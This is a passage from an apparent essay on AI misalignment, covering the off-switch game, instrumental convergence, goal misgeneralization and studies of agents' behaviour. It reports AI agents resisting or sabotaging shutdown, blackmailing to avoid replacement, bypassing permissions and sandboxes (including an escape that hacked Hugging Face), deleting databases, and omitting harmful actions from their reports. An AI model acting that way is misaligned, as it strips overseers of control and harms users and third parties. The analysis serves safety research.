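
The psychologist James Reason draws a related distinction in *Human Error* (1990) between slips, which are actions that do not go as planned, and mistakes, which are faults in the plan itself. Reason's "mistakes" include both choosing a bad objective and choosing bad means to a good one, whereas DeepMind's use of the word depends on what the system knew. For AI agents, bad objectives and bad means need to be treated separately because new information affects them differently.

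Suppose the billing agent has cancelled a €3,000 debt owed by a customer, Marlow. The agent may have made a slip, entering the wrong number when it meant to cancel a duplicate invoice. It may have read an old notice that Marlow was bankrupt and falsely believed that nobody could collect the debt. Or it may have known that Marlow could pay and cancelled the debt anyway, because its objective is to keep the list of unpaid debts short.

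The manager can test for this by replying that Marlow is solvent and the company wants the money. An agent that removed the debt by accident will see that the record differs from what it intended, and an agent that believed the old notice will see that its reason for removing the debt no longer holds. Either will restore the debt. An agent whose objective is a short list has no reason to restore it, because the reply has no bearing on the list's length.

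New evidence corrects a false belief but does not by itself correct a wrong objective. If the manager mentions that the list updates only at noon, an agent with a wrong objective will still take this into account, because true beliefs about the accounts help it shorten the list. It has reason to resist only a change to its objective or an order to stop.

A false belief can also prevent its own correction. An agent that mistakes the manager's emails for a fraudster's will ignore the message that would correct its mistake, even if its objective is exactly what the company wants.

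*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog *Thing of Things*, gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not. Better aim would make the drone safer in the first case but more dangerous in the second.

Whether an error counts as a belief or an objective depends partly on how developers build the agent. Suppose the billing agent's objective is to do what the manager wants, and it believes that the manager wants a short list, however the agent shortens it. The error is then a belief about the manager, and the manager's reaction to the cancelled debts is evidence against it.

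### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot's objective is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that being off is worth 0. Going ahead without asking is worth

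$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

If the robot waits, a reliable human will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly sure its plan is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If $U$ is the plan's value to the human and the human always decides correctly, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

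$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The left-hand term (9 here) is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the right-hand term (2 here) is what it would lose by going ahead regardless. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting. If the human also wrongly stops 5 percent of good plans, waiting lowers the expected value by 0.5. The table shows how the comparison changes with the robot's confidence. In the last column, the human misjudges 5 percent of good plans and 5 percent of bad plans.

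| Robot's probability that the plan is bad | Going ahead | Waiting for a reliable human | Waiting for a human who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.45 |
| 3% | 9.1 | 9.7 | 9.19 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.50 |

With the fallible human, the robot stops deferring once it puts the chance of a bad plan below about 2.6 percent. A robot that puts this chance at 10 percent would defer even to a human who was wrong 18 percent of the time.

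An agent is sometimes right to refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger is an agent that is overconfident in its plan. But developers cannot just make agents as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want cannot pick a useful plan to propose. In the researchers' simulations, this trade-off became worse as the agent had more actions to choose from.

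Later versions of the game keep the role of uncertainty but make the human less perfect. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot may reason better than the human while knowing less about what the human wants, so whether it defers depends on its confidence in both its reasoning and its knowledge of what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable the switch. In that model, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch working, but uncertainty may not be enough.

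The robot waits because the human's decision is evidence about what the robot is trying to maximize. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with lightning, which might also turn the robot off but would give it no information about its plan. The manager's decision to stop a billing agent is equally uninformative to the agent if its only objective is a short list. The game shows how to build an agent that accepts correction, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent with a settled, wrong objective will do so.

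The game also assumes that the robot can learn more only by asking the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another way, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

### When the uncertainty itself contains a bug

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this solution works only if programmers have specified the robot's uncertainty correctly. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and both are equally likely. The robot is correctly uncertain about $\theta$, but in one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

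A robot with the wrong sign calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the action whatever it learns about $\theta$. If the human orders a shutdown, the robot must treat the order as one of the occasional random errors it expects from people, because its formula implies that nobody sensible would give it. When $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens 5 percent of the time, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. The human gains at most 2 the rest of the time, so deploying the robot leads to a loss on average, with or without a shutdown command.

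The typing error is as ordinary as the billing program's missing date check. Nobody chose it for its effect, and it would be easy to fix if someone found it. But it is in the part of the program that determines what counts as a reason to stop, so it makes the robot ignore people who try to stop it. An undirected error can therefore make the fourth premise fail.

Carey gives another case in which the agent's objective is not wrong. A robot's software fails to distinguish a better action from a worse one and records both as the same action. The robot repeatedly watches the human choose the better one, concludes that it predicts the human perfectly, and then repeatedly performs the worse one. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will ignore that instruction forever while recording that it always obeys.

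Carey proposes hard-coding the shutdown command so that obeying it doesn't depend on the robot's judgment. The human can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown. The outcome is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the command applies, it does so and the losses return. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, and an agent with no incentive to remove or avoid it. Engineers know how to verify such a module, but the incentive is harder to eliminate because it depends on the agent's objective.

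### Why most objectives favour staying on

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different objectives would have reason to do some of the same things, including keeping themselves running. Bostrom called his version the "instrumental convergence thesis". Stuart Russell summarizes the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent has this reason if it is more likely to achieve its objective by continuing to run, even if it has no fear of death.

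Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove this in 2021 by counting objectives. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If we assign four different values to the four outcomes at random, shutting down is best in only a quarter of the assignments. This share shrinks as more outcomes become available to an agent that keeps running.

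*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects a better result from staying on, and try to get it pressed if it expects a better result from being off. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Vincent Conitzer has proposed using the tendency to seek shutdown by building an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off.

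### How strong the reason is

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent may have no reason to pursue something that would help it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most do not try to become one, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Any argument about what AI agents will do has to account for such drawbacks.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, including desires about how things come about. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. Over a series of decisions, it does tend to prefer actions that leave it more choices later, but this is different from trying to survive. For example, if the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again each time it survives,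 most of its possible plans begin with roulette.

Gallow finds that agents do tend to preserve their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or accept new desires that will make it choose $a$. The possible results are $a$ with the old desires, $b$ with the old desires, and $a$ with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one the agent likes best, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow accepts that such an agent may not let people shut it down to change its desires. On this analysis, an agent is more likely to resist being retrained than merely being switched off.

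Southan, Ward and Semler reply, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to a goal only while the agent has that goal, so an agent that has dropped the goal can no longer fail to meet the requirement. This seems right about what counts as irrational, but it is less reassuring about an agent that picks actions by their expected effect on its present objective, since such an agent would usually give accepting a new objective a low score.

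In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues against the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown outcome with Dreamland, a large network of harmless outcomes, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the simplified version above, if Dreamland contained a hundred outcomes and there were three ordinary ones, Dreamland would be the best choice in about 97 percent of assignments. Either engineers can solve the problem by giving agents access to Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep outcomes are much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of outcomes, so the original counting argument loses its force too.

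Thorstad adds that agents can have many objectives at once. Money would help with most of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The same could hold for an AI agent whose objectives included both finishing its work and respecting the people it worked for.

He makes a related point about Thornley's theorem by describing his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers eating the thing until he tells it to drop it, and then prefers dropping it. An agent could likewise prefer finishing a task to stopping, but prefer stopping once someone asks. This describes well what developers want, but it covers only how the agent responds to an order. A dog that always drops things on command may still learn to eat them out of earshot. Similarly, the billing agent might obey every order to stop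 but turn off the alerts that would lead the manager to give one.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow that stopping an agent early makes it less likely to achieve any objective that takes time, so the argument does not need random desires or a count of outcomes. Clark limits this claim to agents that treat their objective as settled and do not expect people's interventions to correct their errors. Agents that are uncertain in the way the off-switch game requires have an incentive to let people stop them.

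Clark also argues that good intentions may not remove the incentive. An agent that wants everyone to do well has no reason to get rid of people, but it could still try to manage the few who can override it. If ten people out of ten million hold that power, harming them would hardly change the total welfare the agent counts.

Clark accepts that we cannot predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size, and the billing agent shows how small the incentive can be. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 5 percent chance that the manager will stop it. Leaving the manager alone is then worth 9.5. If the agent could safely reduce this chance to 1 percent, interfering would be worth 9.9, a gain of 0.4. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that someone notices the interference and stops the agent for it, interfering is worth only about 8.9.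 The agent then does better to leave the manager alone, even though its objective is just as bad as before.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the older argument and finds a similar limit to it. Tarsney shows formally that power is useful for most final goals, but also that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. For a company's billing agent, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than any general theorem about goals.

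An agent with wrong objectives may or may not resist repair, depending on what else it values and how likely resistance is to work. Its reasons for resisting may also be mixed. When agents in one set of shutdown experiments protected themselves or something else, they cited their own fate in 37 percent of cases and the task in 30 percent, according to *SurvAIval* (2026).

### A reversed sign

When OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of GPT-2's reward, the model learned to write offensive text instead of gibberish. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues explain why the result was fluent. They were training the model to write text that people would rate highly, with a penalty for drifting away from natural language. Roughly, training maximized

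$$r - \beta d$$

where $r$ is the predicted human rating, $d$ is the distance from the original model's writing, and $\beta$ sets how much the distance matters.

If a slip reverses the sign of the whole expression, training maximizes $-r + \beta d$, which rewards text for being both badly rated and unlike natural language. The likely result is gibberish that anyone would recognize as a malfunction. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty a second time, which cancelled the first reversal and left $-r - \beta d$. Training therefore looked for the lowest-rated text that still read like English. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

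The harm had a direction because training had searched for it, so the first premise of the locality argument failed. The fourth premise held, since nothing suggests that the model would have resisted retraining. GPT-2 could not act on the computers that were training it. Carey's example illustrates what the same typing error could do in a system that decides for itself whether to obey an order.

### Learning the wrong objective from the right reward

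An agent can also learn a wrong objective when the code and the reward are both correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. An example is the agent Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which might have learned to seek either doors or red things.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrates goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

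The agent had earned its reward only for reaching coins, so the reward was correct. But in every training level, getting to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin, so nothing in training favoured the objective the researchers meant. The agent still dodged the enemies, so it was not simply bad at the game. Its objective may have been little more than a habit of going right, and the experiment does not show that it made plans, but putting the coin in plain view did not change what it did.

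*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when researchers varied its training by placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level. This small variation was enough to separate the two objectives. The result supports the view that such failures are engineering problems, which can be repaired by finding out what the training data failed to distinguish.

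A wrong objective may be hard to detect, because an agent that has one can still succeed often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The researchers thought the small difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 percent figure might conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin but was not very good at getting it.

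Thorstad doubts that such results will carry over to advanced systems. The agents in these experiments are very simple, whereas a language model is trained on text about nearly every area of human life and can explain why collecting keys and ignoring treasure chests would miss the point of a game. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

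This is good evidence that language models understand instructions better than a game-playing agent does, but weaker evidence about what they do when training rewards something else. Shen's small model could read the limit on its calls to an outside service, and it learned to break that limit more often when only the task score counted. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) similarly think that models that imitate human writing tend to pick up roughly human goals, but that newer training, which rewards correct answers to hard problems, may move them away from those goals. Today's agents get a lot of this newer training.

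### Misalignments that testing can find

In 2026 an engineer with long experience of testing chips and self-driving cars argued that many misalignments are specification bugs, like the instruction to "clear the overdue list". Nobody can list every requirement in advance, but engineers find the missing ones by testing and add them. For instance, a delivery robot once stood still on a pavement and blocked a wheelchair user from leaving a crossing. Its makers had never considered that a robot could be unsafe while standing still.

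On this view, the categories overlap but neither contains the other. A medical system that misses a rare disease absent from its training has a bug but is not misaligned. The engineer imagines six ways in which the same system could be misaligned:

1. It marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this earns reward and nobody has told it not to.
2. It is careful only when a doctor is present, because the severe cases in its training were also the ones with a doctor present.
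3. It prescribes a treatment that is too expensive because its reward favours it, and sincerely gives a plausible medical reason.
4. It knows that cutting a corner falls below the standard of care and does it anyway, without hiding it.
5. It cuts corners and hides this, but only where it expects someone to check.
6. It has a hidden objective that lasts from one task to the next, recognizes when people are testing it and changes its behaviour to mislead them.

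The system that is careful only around doctors has the same fault as the CoinRun agent. Engineers can find it by treating severity and supervision as separate variables and testing every combination, including severe cases with no doctor. Chip designers call this coverage-driven verification. They describe the range of situations a design might face, generate tests across that range, and track which combinations they have tried. The method can also catch a system that hides its shortcuts only where it expects a check, because random tests will reach places where it did not expect one.

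The engineer makes an exception for the system with a lasting hidden objective. Software bugs do not change in response to testing, though they can seem hidden because those left after long testing tend to be in obscure parts of the program. A system that recognizes tests can behave well in all of them. If testers stop finding new problems, the remaining risk may be low, or their tests may have stopped reaching new situations. A capable AI system may also have adapted to the tests.

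Fixing the simpler faults helps to distinguish these explanations because it leaves fewer innocent reasons for odd results. Testers can also examine saved copies from earlier in training. If a system gradually learned to deceive, an early copy might do it clumsily, behaving slightly differently in obvious tests than elsewhere, and the difference would widen in later copies. This method would not work if the ability appeared suddenly, or if even the early copies recognized the new tests.

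The argument is persuasive for most of the six cases, and it supports the view that AI failures are ordinary engineering failures. But the cases are hypothetical, so they cannot show how common each one is, and the engineer accepts that strategic deception may account for most of the risk. Strategic deception also undermines the statistics behind ordinary testing. Bishop and colleagues' 4,602 successful tests supported a claim about future failures only if the tests would have detected every failure and resembled real use. A system that conceals its failures violates the first condition, and one that behaves differently when it recognizes a test violates the second.

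## What AI agents do when an ordinary error blocks their task

When an ordinary program needs a file that isn't there, it usually stops and reports an error. An AI agent may look for the file instead. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents respond to a harmless error by doing something unsafe or harmful, with no attacker involved. They call this an "accidental meltdown".

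### Seven harmless errors

The researchers ran each agent in a container, a software environment that could simulate errors in the computer's files and on the web. They gave it simple requests, such as summarizing a file in two sentences, running an accounting script or analyzing the data on a web page. The agent encountered one of seven errors in some runs and none in the rest.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four agent programs, which connect a model to its tools, and ran a small pilot study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Another language model then read the record of each run and looked for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including reading unrelated private files, getting around access controls, contacting strangers and making false claims about the result. It rated the severity of each as low, medium or high.

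In 1,297 (65 percent) of the 2,000 runs with an error, the agent showed at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and these runs averaged two such behaviours each. Across 406 successful runs without an error, the grading model flagged one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The runs with errors had 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 0.41 per 1,000 in the successful runs without errors.

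The rate depended heavily on the error. The table leaves out the 80 pilot runs.

| Error | Runs | Share with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses access after too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| File requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| Local file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web page is missing | 840 | 69.5% |
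| Web page arrives without the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| Script needs software that does not exist | 180 | 10.6% |

The wording of the requests may explain the two low rates. The user asked whether a step in the accounting script had run, so an agent could complete the task by reporting that it had not. When a web page arrived incomplete, the agent could still summarize the part it received. The other five errors usually left the agent with no result to give the user.

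Rewording a request changed the rate by at most 17 percentage points. However, none of the requests included instructions for what to do if the agent got stuck, so the experiment does not show how much such instructions would have helped.

The agents mentioned only about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports. Some of the unreported behaviours were only plans or failed attempts, but the agents also left out 41 percent of the behaviours that succeeded. A user who read only the final report would often not know there was anything to repair.

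### Capability, effort and persistence

Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest to the largest version of GPT-5.4: searching local files, searching the web, reading files outside the task, getting around websites' limits and weakening the security of web connections. These behaviours also depend most on skill and inventiveness. The other eight showed no steady rise. Jha and colleagues describe their evidence on capability as limited because they had fewer runs for models other than GPT-5 and the trend comes from one company's models.

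GPT-5 had meltdowns at every reasoning effort setting, and higher settings generally made some behaviours more common, such as trying to use administrator rights.

In the pilot study, Claude Opus 4.8 did half of its runs normally and half in a persistence mode, which keeps the agent working until it reaches the user's goal. The number of medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 in the normal runs to 52 in the persistence runs. In one run, the agent worked out that the network was blocking a website, noted this and stopped. The persistence mode then made it continue. It got around the block and saved the method in notes that later sessions could read, though the data it was looking for had never existed. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved notes. As in Cai and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, ordinary control code supplied persistence that the model lacked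 on its own.

Limiting the length of runs would prevent some meltdowns, but it would also stop runs that would have succeeded. Stopping every run after three steps would have prevented 70 percent of the meltdowns but cut off half of the successful runs without errors. A limit of ten steps would have cut off only 11 percent of those runs but prevented only 20 percent of the meltdowns.

### How serious the behaviour was

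The 65 percent figure depends on a language model's judgment. Human experts checked 260 of its labels and agreed with 96.5 percent of the behaviours and 89.2 percent of the severity ratings. The researchers also had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regrade 150 of the runs that the first had labelled as meltdowns, and it gave the same label to 82 percent of them. If that rate held for all such runs, the overall figure would fall to about 53 percent.

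The definition of "unsafe" matters more, because any attempt to use administrator rights counted as at least medium severity. In the runs where the agent was denied access to a file, the user had asked for something in that file, and the agent could use administrator rights without a password. Some users would have wanted it to use them. The researchers argue that this permissive set-up matches how many people use such agents, but the rates would probably be lower on a more restricted computer.

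Some of the failures were mistakes rather than searches for a way around the error. In 120 runs with a missing web page, the coding agent Codex, using GPT-5, made 80 false or unsupported claims. When Codex had a meltdown after this error, it took on average 94 percent fewer steps than in its runs without an error, so many of the claims probably came from giving up too early. In a run with another agent program, the agent tried to work around a missing dataset by looking for a saved copy, but received a search engine's page instead. It mistook the page's code for the data, analysed it and reported the results as findings.

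The damage was mostly small, partly because the agents could reach little of value. The researchers supplied the files, and the email tool only simulated sending. This fits Carlsmith's point that a system's existing power limits the damage it can do. The researchers also checked the agents' network connections and found no unauthorized contact with outsiders.

One trial run did have consequences outside the container. An agent using GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it read every text file in the researcher's public code. One of them contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with making a biological weapon. As a result, OpenAI blocked the account and notified the billing contact. The university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. Nothing in the agent's search for the missing file was meant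 to set off an alarm.

### When a bug starts a search

In these experiments, agents given legitimate tasks often responded to an ordinary error by looking for another way to complete the task. In one run, an agent needed a value from a file it had no permission to read in order to answer a question. It looked through the surrounding system, discovered that it could use administrator rights, and printed a large collection of stored settings that happened to include the value. It then answered the question without opening the file.

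The settings also included the researchers' access key for OpenAI's models. Exposing the key didn't help the agent answer, so that harm was a side effect. But getting around the permission was part of why the agent's method worked. A single action can therefore be a goal-directed failure in one respect and an undirected error in another.

This makes the record of past software bugs a weaker guide to how agents will behave. The record mostly covers what happens when a program hits an error, such as a missing file, and stops. If a company replaces the program with an agent, the same bug can still occur but have different consequences. One assumption in the model of three safeguards was that an agent would keep looking for routes after a refusal. In these experiments, many agents did so without being told to get past a safeguard.

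Still, the experiments do not show that agents will overcome every obstacle. About a third of the runs with errors had no medium- or high-severity behaviour, and many attempts at such behaviour failed. In GPT-5's runs, 58 to 85 percent of these attempts succeeded, depending on the agent program.

### Blunders and workarounds in deployed agents

Companies and users have reported agents doing similar damage in ordinary use. Some of these incidents were blunders, in which nothing steered the agent towards the harm. Others were workarounds, in which the agent found a way to do something that its permissions or surroundings should have prevented.

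In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The available accounts describe no obstacle that deleting the data would have removed, so the deletion looks like a blunder. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

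Lemkin also said that the agent fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, and an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that the company recovered the data. A false claim that recovery is impossible can delay a repair even if the agent has no goal that the repair would threaten.

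Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an OpenClaw agent to manage her email. In February 2026 she told it to suggest what to delete but wait for her approval. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

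According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its earlier work to make room for more. That explanation makes the first deletions a blunder with an ordinary technical cause, but it does not fully explain why the agent also ignored her later commands to stop. The agent persisted, though nothing in her account suggests that it was looking for a way around her commands.

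In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted it, along with the backups, according to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026). Using a key it happened to find was a workaround, but the deletion may have been a blunder, since destroying the database is unlikely to have helped with the task. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody could have noticed and stopped it that quickly, so the harm depended almost entirely on how much access the key gave.

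Mistakes can do as much harm. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. It acted on a false belief, like the grid agent's about the weak power line. Another agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

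Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without an attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage. The collection shows that these incidents are not isolated, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

### Agents that broke out of tests

AI companies reported more harmful workarounds in 2026, though these happened in tests. In July, OpenAI's models were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that thousands of agents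 escaped and hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites or leaked users' private images.

This incident is less direct evidence about ordinary errors than Jha and colleagues' experiment, because the sandbox was a deliberate barrier and the task already called for hacking skills. But the harm to others was substantial even though the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. In several such incidents at different companies, the agents' search led them out through an ordinary bug, either a configuration error or an unintended internet connection.

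OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes after the July attack, but on 20 September an agent working on an information-search task still sent a message to a public chatbot through a network service it could reach. Kahn reports that OpenAI attributed this to a gap in its network restrictions and stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the problem.

Engineers can still learn from such failures in the usual way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and to monitor whole runs, then restored limited access. It also concluded that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

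### When the obstacle is a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested what models do when the obstacle is their own shutdown. A model worked through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it was told that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer it was running on.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that some models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown and found ways to sabotage it. Critics blamed unclear instructions. Palisade, which tested the models, then told them that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell but did not disappear, and Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent.

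Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test that varied the instructions. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and say to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing the shutdown takes priority | 100% |
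| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which it did in 7 percent of runs. Even harmless steps, such as saving its work, counted as non-compliance, so the other 93 percent of runs did not necessarily involve sabotage. With the warning, the model did not comply immediately in 16 percent of runs, and in some of these it tried to disable the shutdown program.

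With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. By Bishop and colleagues' calculation for software tests, 1,000 runs without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5 percent. This bound applies only to this test and this wording. Google DeepMind found that its own instructions worked better than Palisade's clarified ones, even in the same test, and it does not claim that its instructions would work everywhere.

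The models may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. This possibility appeared in Gemini's written reasoning in 89 percent of the runs in which the model had a warning but did not comply immediately. Both the runs in which it complied and those in which it resisted are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it treated the threat as real.

The DeepMind researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. They class the behavior as an accident risk, not as a model pursuing its own agenda. Palisade favors a fairly similar explanation. It suspects that reinforcement learning taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions.

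An unclear instruction is a specification fault, so these results support the view that AI failures are ordinary engineering failures, at least in their cause and repair. But a model that disables a shutdown program to finish its maths problems is still pursuing a goal, as we would expect from Omohundro and Bostrom's argument.

A reader commenting on the DeepMind post made the related objection that the model had recognized that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers could add an instruction for each unwanted behaviour they discovered, but the reader doubted that this would work in the long run. One of the researchers replied that explaining the results required only a narrow version of that reasoning, about one task in one situation, and that the results were not evidence of a general tendency towards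 self-preservation.

The reader's worry is strongest for obstacles nobody anticipated. A developer who expects a shutdown can write a rule about shutdowns. Jha and colleagues' agents ran into missing files and overloaded websites, and their users had written no rules for these. A single general instruction to stop and ask might or might not have covered them all.

Other experiments leave it unclear how much improving the instructions would help. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in a later Google DeepMind study, scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Companies' real prompts almost never stressed it. But the forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* says that in Anthropic's tests, models continued to blackmail people to avoid replacement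 even when the prompts contained explicit safety warnings. Fortune also reports an experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. Those prompts did not stress the importance of completing a goal, so such emphasis does not explain the result.

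## Whether AI errors are scattered or consistent

If a company ran its billing agent on the same accounts a hundred times, the agent might send reminders in some runs, cancel valid debts in others, and in a few lose track of the task and rename customers. An agent whose failures vary that much does not seem to be working steadily against the company. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to fail mostly in this scattered way, and their experiments are the best evidence so far that AI failures will resemble ordinary accidents.

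### The hot mess theory

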